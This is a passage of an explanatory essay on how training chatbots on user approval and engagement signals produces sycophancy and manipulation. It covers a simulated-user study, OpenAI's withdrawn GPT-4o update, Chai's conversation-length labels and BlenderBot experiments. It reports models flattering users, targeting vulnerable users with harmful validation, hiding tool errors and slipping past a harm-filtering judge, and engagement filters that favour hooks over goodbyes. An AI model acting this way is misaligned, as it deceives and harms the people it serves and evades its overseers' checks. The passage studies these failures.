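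The second was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation before training and removed those it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's feedback. The researchers tried a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best, and their benefits didn't add up when combined.

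In therapy-talk, the filter recognized most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to write them. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost all of the conversations. According to the blog post, the model learned from the mild cases that got through. If slightly indulgent replies consistently score higher than slightly stricter ones, training makes the model more indulgent, even beyond the replies it was rewarded for. One model trained with a filter told a truck driver that smoking was a necessity for his job and that the model was there "to support you, not to change your habits". The same filter could have blocked most of the harmful replies before the user saw them.

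In the booking-assistance task, the filter changed how the model manipulated users. The model stopped inventing successful bookings, which the judge caught, and began talking users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The judge had access to the error and was instructed to count hiding errors from users as deception, but it still let such replies through.

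A companion app could run into the same problem if it filtered its training data for guilt-tripping farewells. If the model is still rewarded when users stay longer, it might start a new story whenever someone says goodnight instead of writing "Please don't leave me." A judge would find it harder to classify this as harmful, and sometimes it would be harmless.

### Is the simulation too easy?

The researchers designed the situation to reward manipulation, so the results may partly reflect that design. The researchers tell the rater outright that some users want approval for harmful plans, and the notes identify those users. The booking tool fails every time. In action-advice, harmful choices always lead to pleasant experiences. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of this are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible situations, and that measuring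 how often it does would take experiments in real use.

They also point out that the model might not have learned to manipulate users, because it had safety training and the algorithm could only reinforce replies that the model happened to produce. Their main defense, however, is the 2% result, which holds even if only a few people reward bad advice. It seems safe to assume that a few do, given the thumbs-up that Claude's users gave to replies confirming their false beliefs.

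The reply addresses how many such users there are, but not how consistent they are. Each simulated user has one fixed wish, which the rater knows. A real person may want permission to drink on Friday and then, on Saturday, resent having received it. Real feedback is also scarce. If users gave hearts at the rate Meta AI's users did, a million messages would bring perhaps twenty hearts from a 2% minority. And a reward model trained on everyone's feedback may predict the majority's taste, in which case training would not reward the chatbot for treating the minority differently. Targeting therefore seems more likely on a very large app whose reward model is given what the chatbot remembers about each user.

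Williams and colleagues cite evidence from real people in a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. The result makes it more credible that models can learn to manipulate the people who reward them, though a model that knows nothing about its judges can't target particular ones.

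Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai. They suggest only that this training could have contributed. Companion apps also attract lonely people and offer them intimacy, so such cases might be more common there whatever the chatbots were trained to maximize.

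### Later experiments

Other researchers have since found that training for approval can make models dishonest. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes models trained to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, including sales and social media. Their performance improved slightly, but deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric increased sharply. Because the models competed for the approval of audiences, the results are better evidence that models learn to pander in general than that they learn to single out vulnerable individuals.

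In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to the 2% experiment. They simulated a mixture of benign and biased users, collected 20,000 conversations and trained the assistant on them. Having 10% biased users was enough to make the model more dishonest. The dishonesty spread beyond the training conversations and was detectable on a standard test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, which has little to do with the users in those conversations.

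That seems to conflict with the selective therapy model's clean test scores, but the share of bad users, the training and the tests all differed. Williams and colleagues also saw some spreading, as their action-advice model consistently lied about bookings despite having no training on them. Targeted manipulation may therefore be easier to detect than the sycophancy scores suggest, if someone runs the right test.

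*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about fixes. Models trained to change people's beliefs showed substantially more misaligned behavior when the reward counted only the size of the change. The researchers then guided the model toward particular strategies, began with a stronger model and included acceptable conduct in the reward. Together these changes made even small models better behaved and more persuasive. This experiment changed the reward itself, whereas the filter in the therapy experiment left the reward for bad advice in place. That difference may be why honesty and success no longer conflicted.

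*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes something similar for systems that offer emotional support. The system would earn a reward for engagement, while a separate constraint limited the emotional risk to the user. The design is meant for testing on simulated users. It depends on measuring emotional risk well, because a model could get around a poor measure as the booking model got around its judge.

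Simulated users are also becoming more realistic. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) presents a simulator for guiding reinforcement learning, trained on large engagement logs. It predicted engagement better on average than a general model with 235 billion parameters, and its predictions improved as the history provided for each user grew from 10 entries to 150. Replacing the scripted users in the therapy experiment with a simulator like this could show whether targeting still emerges. The simulator could also give a company a good idea of what each person will reward, which the scripted rater had.

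## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Unlike Meta's experiment with hearts, the update was not set up as a test, and it changed several things at once. But OpenAI published an explanation, and employees later told reporters how the company had chosen the model.

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. For each update, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. Users' preferences already influenced these releases. In its notes on an August 2024 update, OpenAI reported that users tended to prefer the new version, but said it could not yet describe exactly how the replies differed.

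The April update combined more recent training data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. In its release notes, the company described GPT-4o as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

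Users began posting absurd examples almost at once. ChatGPT told one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several more worrying examples. In one, a user described stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Some users were deliberately baiting the chatbot by then, and screenshots can't show how common such replies were.

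On Sunday evening Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (BGR, *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

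*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses copies of the system prompt that a hacker extracted before and after it was changed. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old wording did not cause the flattery, although an employee had written that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Other observers reported that the "vibe" phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI says that the new prompt, a temporary measure, mitigated much of the damage, but the company still replaced the whole model, which suggests that the flattery came mainly from training.

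### OpenAI's diagnosis

In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the other changes, had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

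An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the honest reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.9. If engineers give one new signal a fifth of the total weight, the flattering reply scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, and honesty still wins. The same is true if they test the other new signal alone. With both in place, the primary signal has only three-fifths of the weight, and the flattering reply scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training now favors flattery, although neither test gave any warning. (OpenAI named only one new signal and did not explain how the memory and data changes had weakened the old one.)

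OpenAI said that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Nothing OpenAI published shows that GPT-4o used memories to identify which users to indulge, the way the therapy-talk model used its notes.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not say in either statement how much weight the thumbs signal had, or compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without it, as Meta's researchers did for hearts. OpenAI's account is still credible on the main point, because users were already well known to like flattery and the company had little to gain from blaming its own training.

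Reports in the *Wall Street Journal* suggest that user approval had shaped GPT-4o for longer than those statements imply. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that a shift inside OpenAI toward user feedback, and away from professional evaluations, had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In a passage quoted on the personal site ziyunli, people involved in the training describe a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily with this method hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o, so engineers kept using the method for later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

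### Why OpenAI released it

Training explains how the model became flattering but not why OpenAI released it, since the company tests its updates first. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave these to some users in an A/B test.

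According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had tried it and said it felt off. The team found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's May 2025 account matches much of this but is vaguer about what the A/B test measured and what the testers objected to.

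| | What OpenAI stated | What the *New York Times* reported |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily |
| Testers' doubts | Some found that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style | The tone team found it too eager to keep talking and to validate users |
| Sycophancy | Hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it | The tone team created a Slack channel to discuss it |
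| Reason for release | Positive signals from the users who tried it | Performance metrics outweighed the tone team's judgment |

The two accounts conflict on whether OpenAI had a specific warning about sycophancy before the release, unless the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a formal finding. OpenAI acknowledges that its release checks included no test for sycophancy and that it was wrong to favor good metrics over the testers' doubts.

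The A/B test was a poor check on whether OpenAI had trained the model too heavily on users' approval. Such a model would score well because the test also measured approval, but so would a model that was simply better. OpenAI needed a measure that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had not already influenced, and the tone team's opinion was the closest thing it had.

It's less clear how much the daily return figures contributed, since HH also led on preference and nobody has published the size of either lead. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial internally. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, rejects time spent as a measure of success but confirms that the company looks at whether users return daily,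 weekly or monthly. OpenAI argues that people come back to a useful product.

Many people who use ChatGPT every day surely benefit from it, but some may return because they find agreement nowhere else. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That may be because unhappy people use it more, but in either case, a company that judges ChatGPT by its number of daily users would count their use as a success.

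### Was the model clingy?

The complaint that HH was too eager to keep talking is the closest thing to clinginess in this case. Meta's users tended to give positive feedback on messages that ended a conversation. If ChatGPT's users do the same, training on thumbs ratings alone should not have made the model prolong conversations.

Several other explanations are possible. OpenAI's release notes suggest it wanted a more proactive model, and a model that guides the conversation can easily become one that prolongs it unnecessarily. The paired comparisons may also have contributed, because they can appear mid-conversation, where users might prefer an answer that offers to do more over one that simply stops. Or HH may have become eager by accident, and the A/B test could then have selected it partly for its eagerness. OpenAI may be able to tell these explanations apart from its internal records,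 but outsiders can't.

Neither OpenAI nor the employees describe GPT-4o as making people feel guilty for leaving. An assistant that ends each answer by offering to write a business plan prolongs the conversation without pretending to be hurt. The case is therefore good evidence that user approval can make a chatbot flattering, weaker evidence that it can make one overeager to talk, and no evidence about manipulative farewells. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and most of its users don't expect it to miss them. "Please stay" would sound much more natural from a companion character, whose users may like hearing it.

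OpenAI had encountered the problem of dependence years earlier through Replika, a companion app. In 2020, Replika was using an OpenAI model, and some of its users had become deeply attached to their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees argued over whether this was too risky or whether adults should be free to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks" and that some harm to users had been foreseen.

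### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a late-March version, known internally as GG, which was one of the "last couple of" updates Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. A *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima in February 2026 also describes the restored model as sycophantic.

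Some of the most serious cases began before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives received many strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot in 2025, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. It isn't clear from these cases how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway. But it is hard to blame the update for all the harm, since some cases began before it and it was public for only a few days. HH may have exaggerated a tendency already present in GPT-4o, which would fit the *Journal*'s reporting on the long use of preference data.

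### GPT-5 and the return of the daily-user goal

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it also responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

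Many users called GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. The company later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of its users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The complaint about the safer model made a warmer personality an obvious thing to try. However, nothing in the report shows that engineers trained a model to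 meet the goal, and a company can also meet such a goal with better search or more advertising.

In a December memo announcing a "code red" over competition from Google, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues say that this meant relying more on the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, including one-click feedback. By their account, Altman thought that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefit, a significant increase in daily users. That view has some basis, because the April failure came from the balance of several signals. A company can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and still give more weight to honesty, and OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. Still, the decision shows how hard it is for a company to give up a signal after seeing it bring users back.

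### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, with settings to adjust it, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that OpenAI also made it because the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to an OpenAI help document.

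The 0.1% figure understates how much some people wanted the model. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat, so those who still used it were probably its most devoted users. Over 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small (2026), and one woman told the BBC that the "death" of her AI husband had left her in tears. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build replacements. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

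These people were using a general assistant as a companion, and many described real benefits. Their attachment doesn't show that GPT-4o manipulated them, since people also become attached to a chatbot that is kind and always available, but it did make the model harder to withdraw. A company that responds to its most committed users may keep a sycophantic model available to the people most affected by it.

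### What the lawsuits have added

Plaintiffs have since tried to prove that OpenAI sought this attachment. By early February 2026, a California judge had ordered that 13 lawsuits be consolidated. They involved users who had killed or tried to kill themselves, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued in June, alleging that OpenAI and Altman had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who nearly died, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and to become an irreplaceable confidant.

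Eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. This allegation goes well beyond OpenAI's admission that it overvalued user feedback, a mistake it could have made by trying to please users and misjudging how. The Lines complaint supports its claim by quoting OpenAI's public admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive.

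Internal records could be much more informative than the complaints. Results for every version in the April A/B test would show how far ahead HH was on daily returns and whether more flattering versions generally brought more people back. If some versions had the same memory features and differed mainly in how training weighted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparing them could also help separate the effect of flattery from the effect of remembering users.

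## Conversation length and retention as training targets

OpenAI used figures on daily use to help decide which finished model to release. Some companion apps go further and score each reply by whether the user keeps writing. The best-documented example is the system Irvine and colleagues built for Chai in 2023. Its labeling rule was meant to find engaging replies, but it also seems to penalize polite goodbyes.

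### Turns per session at Microsoft

Microsoft measured a companion chatbot by conversation length years before Chai did. It launched XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's main measure, conversation-turns per session, which is the average number of exchanges in one conversation. It rose from 5 in the first version to 23 by 2016, and it was still 23 in July 2018, when XiaoIce had 660 million users. Conversations between people averaged 9 in the company's own study.

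Zhou and colleagues knew that this number was easy to inflate. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" gets some extra turns and then loses the user. So they averaged it over one to six months, and they accepted features that shorten a session, such as controlling the lights, because they expected useful features to bring people back. But a long averaging period doesn't fully solve the problem. If users with short sessions quit first, the average goes up because they have no more sessions to count. Microsoft also counted active users, which would reveal such a loss.

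Some users had very long conversations with XiaoIce, including one text conversation of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. Microsoft capped each session at 30 minutes so that users would take breaks, an early case of a company limiting conversation length while also trying to increase it.

Zhou and colleagues also print a conversation in which a user, exhausted from waiting for a late train, says good night and XiaoIce answers, "But I am not sleepy yet." They present the exchange as an example of empathy. In another conversation, XiaoIce says good night back. Two examples are too few to show whether the metric influenced either reply.

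### How Chai labeled replies

Irvine and colleagues used nearly the same measure, which they call mean conversation length. For *m* sessions, where *N*₁ is the number of user messages in the first session, *N*₂ the number in the second and so on, it is

MCL = (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₘ) / *m*.

Retention on day *X* is

Retention(*X*) = (new users who chat on day *X*) / (all new users in the test group).

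A few very long sessions make the average length unstable, however many sessions one collects. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore count only conversations of up to 100 messages. If a filter stretches a session from 90 messages to 120, the session drops out of the calculation and the average falls. The published gains in length also exclude the very long sessions, where one would look for compulsive use.

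To train a reward model, the researchers needed a label for every reply, and they took it from what the user did next. In a session with *N* replies, the last *K* get the label 0 and all earlier ones get 1:

*y*ᵢ = 1 if *i* ≤ *N* − *K*, and *y*ᵢ = 0 if *i* > *N* − *K*.

A reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. (The formula printed in the paper gives reply *N* − *K* + 1 both labels, but the definition of *K* in the text shows that it should be labelled 0.) With *K* = 1, only the last reply is labelled 0. Irvine and colleagues tried *K* = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 2 worked best.

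They tried a second label, based on the button that asks for a new reply. A reply gets 0 if the user pressed the button and 1 if not. A third label combines the two, so a reply gets 1 only if the conversation went on and the user did not ask for a replacement.

These labels cost nothing to collect. Chai Research, the company behind the app, reported on its blog that 70 million replies a day yielded about 14 million requests for a new reply and 6 million conversation endings, but only 700,000 star ratings. The quantity matters because the filter kept improving as the researchers added data. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, whereas a tenfold larger reward model added only 5.

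The reward model was small even for 2023. In most tests it was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and it read the last 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) of the conversation. It scored four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. Sixteen candidates would have made conversations about 14% longer than four, but they take longer to compute. When the researchers added one second of delay to every reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

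### What the rule does to a goodbye

Suppose a user is chatting late in the evening. The chatbot's seventh reply is "You sound tired. Maybe get some rest?", and the user writes that they have to be up at six and says good night. The eighth reply could be "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow." The user closes the app, and the session ends with eight replies.

The eighth reply could instead be a hook: "Good night. I had the strangest dream about you, by the way." The user asks what the dream was, the chatbot answers in a ninth reply, and the user leaves. The table gives the labels for each case.

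| Reply | Goodbye, *K* = 1 | Hook, *K* = 1 | Goodbye, *K* = 2 | Hook, *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh (suggests rest) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eighth (goodbye or hook) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ninth (describes the dream) | – | 0 | – | 0 |

With *K* = 1, the graceful goodbye gets 0 because it is the last reply of its session, and the hook gets 1 because it drew one more message. With *K* = 2, the hook has to draw two more messages to get a 1. That makes the rule a little harder to satisfy with a simple trick, but the suggestion to get some rest now gets 0 as well, because the user took it and left.

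The scores from a reward model trained on millions of examples depend on how often each kind of reply keeps people writing, and one session has little effect on them. If 5% of users write again after a graceful goodbye and 25% after a hook, an accurate reward model will score the goodbye 0.05 and the hook 0.25. The app will then send a hook whenever one of the four candidates contains one. If one candidate in ten includes a hook, users who say good night will get a hook 34% of the time.

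This is an inference from the labeling rule. Irvine and colleagues did not test it or report what their chatbot wrote when users said goodbye. But Chai's own description of the labels supports it. In the blog post, the company's first answer to what makes a response bad is that the response led to the end of the conversation.

The inference also assumes that hooks keep users in the conversation. The app compares candidate replies at the same point in a conversation, so a chatbot's goodbye loses only if another reply is more likely to make the user stay. If people who say good night leave regardless, graceful and clinging replies both get 0, and the reward model can't learn to prefer either. But clinging replies do seem to keep some users, since manipulative farewells sometimes increased engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times, according to Harvard Gazette. A small reward model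 might still fail to learn the pattern. Chai released its labeled conversations and its models, so an outsider could check by having the reward model score pairs of graceful and clinging replies to the same goodbye.

Many sessions end for reasons unrelated to the last reply, such as a bus arriving or a phone dying. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, and the data show a spike in conversations that end at exactly that length. Under the rule, the last reply before the paywall also gets a 0. These errors mostly add noise because they affect good and bad replies alike, so more data reduces their effect. More data doesn't correct the scores for goodbyes, which get a 0 nearly every time because they nearly always come last in a session.

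Retry labels don't penalize goodbyes. Users rarely ask for a new version of "Sleep well", so a goodbye is labeled 1. The combined label does penalize goodbyes, because it also requires the conversation to continue.

Training on heart reactions had the opposite effect at Meta, where the model said goodbye too often. If an app trained on both hearts and continuation labels, the two errors might partly cancel, though how well would depend on the weight given to each signal.

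### Longer sessions or more returning users

Irvine and colleagues tested their filters on Chai's users, comparing each with the same chatbot without a filter. With 12 million training examples, filters trained on continuation labels made conversations 51% longer, and those trained on retry labels made them 21% longer. One would expect continuation labels to have the larger effect, because predicting whether the user will write again is close to predicting conversation length.

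In these tests, the researchers followed users for about twelve hours. In a separate test, they gave each filter its own group of new users for thirty days. The filters in that test were weaker, but the researchers could now compare conversation length with retention.

| Label used for the filter | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
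| No request for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

Continuation labels lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Retry labels hardly lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many extra users as continuation labels did (24.7% versus 12.1%). Given the margins of error, that difference is probably real, but the difference between retry labels and the combined label (30.3%) could easily be chance, so the combined label may be no better than retry labels alone.

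In the thirty-day test, retention rose by more than 30% with conversations only 17% longer, and the filter that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The paper's abstract gives a different impression, reporting that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70% and that this "translates to" the gain in retention.

To compare these percentages, suppose that without a filter, 80 of 1,000 new users are active on day 30 and each sends ten messages that day. The continuation filter would give about 90 users sending 12.4 messages each, or 1,110 messages. The retry filter would give about 100 users sending 10.4 each, or 1,030 messages. A company that sells subscriptions and pays for the computing behind every reply should prefer the retry filter, while one that shows an ad after every few messages might prefer the continuation filter.

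It's less clear why retry labels did so much better. The continuation filter reduced requests for new replies slightly more than the retry filter did, but its users were still less likely to return, so removing bad replies that drive people away doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. The continuation filter may also have selected replies that held people's attention in ways they did not enjoy. Irvine and colleagues don't examine this, and finding out would require comparing the replies.

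Conversation length and retention are likely to diverge at times. A person may stay for an hour because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, and then delete the app. Another may reach a satisfying stopping point in a story after ten minutes and look forward to the next evening. The first session scores better on length and the second on retention. The two measures can still rise together, as they did with all three of Chai's filters.

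However, the Chai researchers normally ran the thirty-day test only on filters that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. A filter that brought people back through shorter, more satisfying sessions would usually have been rejected before anyone measured its retention.

### Provoking a reply

Chai's researchers report how long people stayed but don't describe what the filtered chatbot wrote. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment and examines the replies. The data came from BlenderBot, a chatbot for open-ended conversation that Meta had put online for the public, and contained 3.1 million messages from users and as many replies.

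The researchers trained a separate classifier for each signal. The signals included whether the user replied at all (Chai's rule with *K* = 1), whether the user's next message had at least 20 words, and whether it had at least five words and sounded positive or joyful. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, and the classifier picked one. GPT-3.5 answered simple questions about whether 200 of the chosen replies per signal showed unwanted behavior, and it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time. Paid annotators compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones.

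| Signal used to pick the reply | Lead over ordinary replies in annotators' votes | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 points | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Next message is positive, five words or more | +6.5 points | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
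| Next message is joyful, five words or more | +9.5 points | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing a chatbot's replies by how likely the user was to answer made controversial and unfriendly replies more common. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies provoke people into writing once more. Choosing replies by how likely the user was to respond with joy halved the number of controversial replies and reduced unfriendly ones by a third.

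Some of these differences rest on few replies. Unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25 out of 200, which could be chance. The rise in controversial replies, from 34 to 49, is more convincing, and the fall to 17 with the joy signal is even clearer. Pang and colleagues describe the first two signals as approximations of conversation length, although neither counts the messages in a session.

The filter selected replies with a higher predicted chance of getting an answer, but annotators liked them no better than BlenderBot's ordinary replies. It also made the chatbot ask for information about 50% more often. Questions are a good way to keep a conversation going, but the filter cannot distinguish a thoughtful question from a needling one if users answer both.

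None of the categories covers farewells, and most people who tried BlenderBot probably didn't think of it as a friend. Still, the experiment shows how a filter can favor an unpleasant way of keeping people in a conversation without anyone intending it. If a user tells a companion app that they are going out tonight, the reply "So you do have time for your other friends" is unfriendly, but it is much harder to leave unanswered than "Have fun."

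Sentiment signals have their own drawback. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as an injustice or something bad that happened that day. A companion rewarded for joyful answers could learn to steer a grieving user toward cheerful topics.

### Why retention is hard to train on

In principle, retention would avoid the problem with goodbyes. If the user says good night, gets a kind answer and comes back for weeks, every reply in that first conversation counts as part of a success. But reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection both need a score for each reply, and retention is a poor way to score individual replies.

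The labels arrive late, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Nie and colleagues found that older data is less useful. They trained one copy of Meta's character model on conversations with the latest version and another on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent data did 10.6% better on how much active users engaged and 1.6% better on how regularly users engaged.

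Retention is also noisy. Each person provides only one yes-or-no result, and people can stop using an app for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as exams starting or a friend moving back to town. In Chai's thirty-day test, each filter's gain had a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. A change that raised retention by 3% would have been hard to distinguish from no change, even though it might be valuable to a company with millions of users.

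The hardest part is still working out which replies caused the result. If one cruel remark drives a user away and engineers score every reply that user received as 0, they penalize the harmless replies too.

Pang and colleagues ran into this difficulty within a single conversation. They tried to predict from one reply how many more messages the user would send. Their best classifier was right 58.7% of the time on data where guessing would be right half the time, and they dropped the signal. Predicting whether the user would reply at all was easier, with 67.8% accuracy. It must be even harder to predict from one reply whether the user will still be using the chatbot next month.

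Chai therefore trained on quicker labels and used a live test to check retention. The blog post calls day-30 retention the company's "north star" and conversation length an approximation to it, chosen partly because a month with a bad model would spoil the app for the people in the test. The live test can reject a model with poor retention, but the chatbot learns its behavior from the quicker labels, including any habits in how it responds to goodbyes.

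Chai's researchers have not always agreed on which measure is a proxy for the other. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that picks one of three models at random for each reply. In this paper, the "main objective" is engagement, measured by the time people spend, and retention is an industry standard that may not match what is really of interest. The models ranked differently on the two measures. Users of one model, Vicuna, left more slowly over the month than users of the blended system, but the time they spent was close to that for the weakest model in the test.

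### What companies have published since

In 2023 Chai used the reward model only as a filter, which Irvine and colleagues called a first step toward reinforcement learning. A press release from CHAI (2025) still lists best-of-N selection, but adds several methods that change the model's parameters. The release also advertises that users spend 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users spend in theirs. Chai Research has more recently announced sustained reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the 2023 chatbot. Its news page also links to a talk about "optimizing for user retention".

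These announcements don't specify the reward. If it still includes continuation labels, any penalty on goodbyes now affects the model itself, so the company could no longer remove it by switching off a filter. A much larger model could also learn subtler ways to get users to send another message than a six-billion-parameter model trained on novels could.

Meta has published far more detail, and its researchers used the same signal more cautiously. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes. As with thumbs ratings, they used its scores to help choose training examples but not as a reward in reinforcement learning. The main reward came from annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were.

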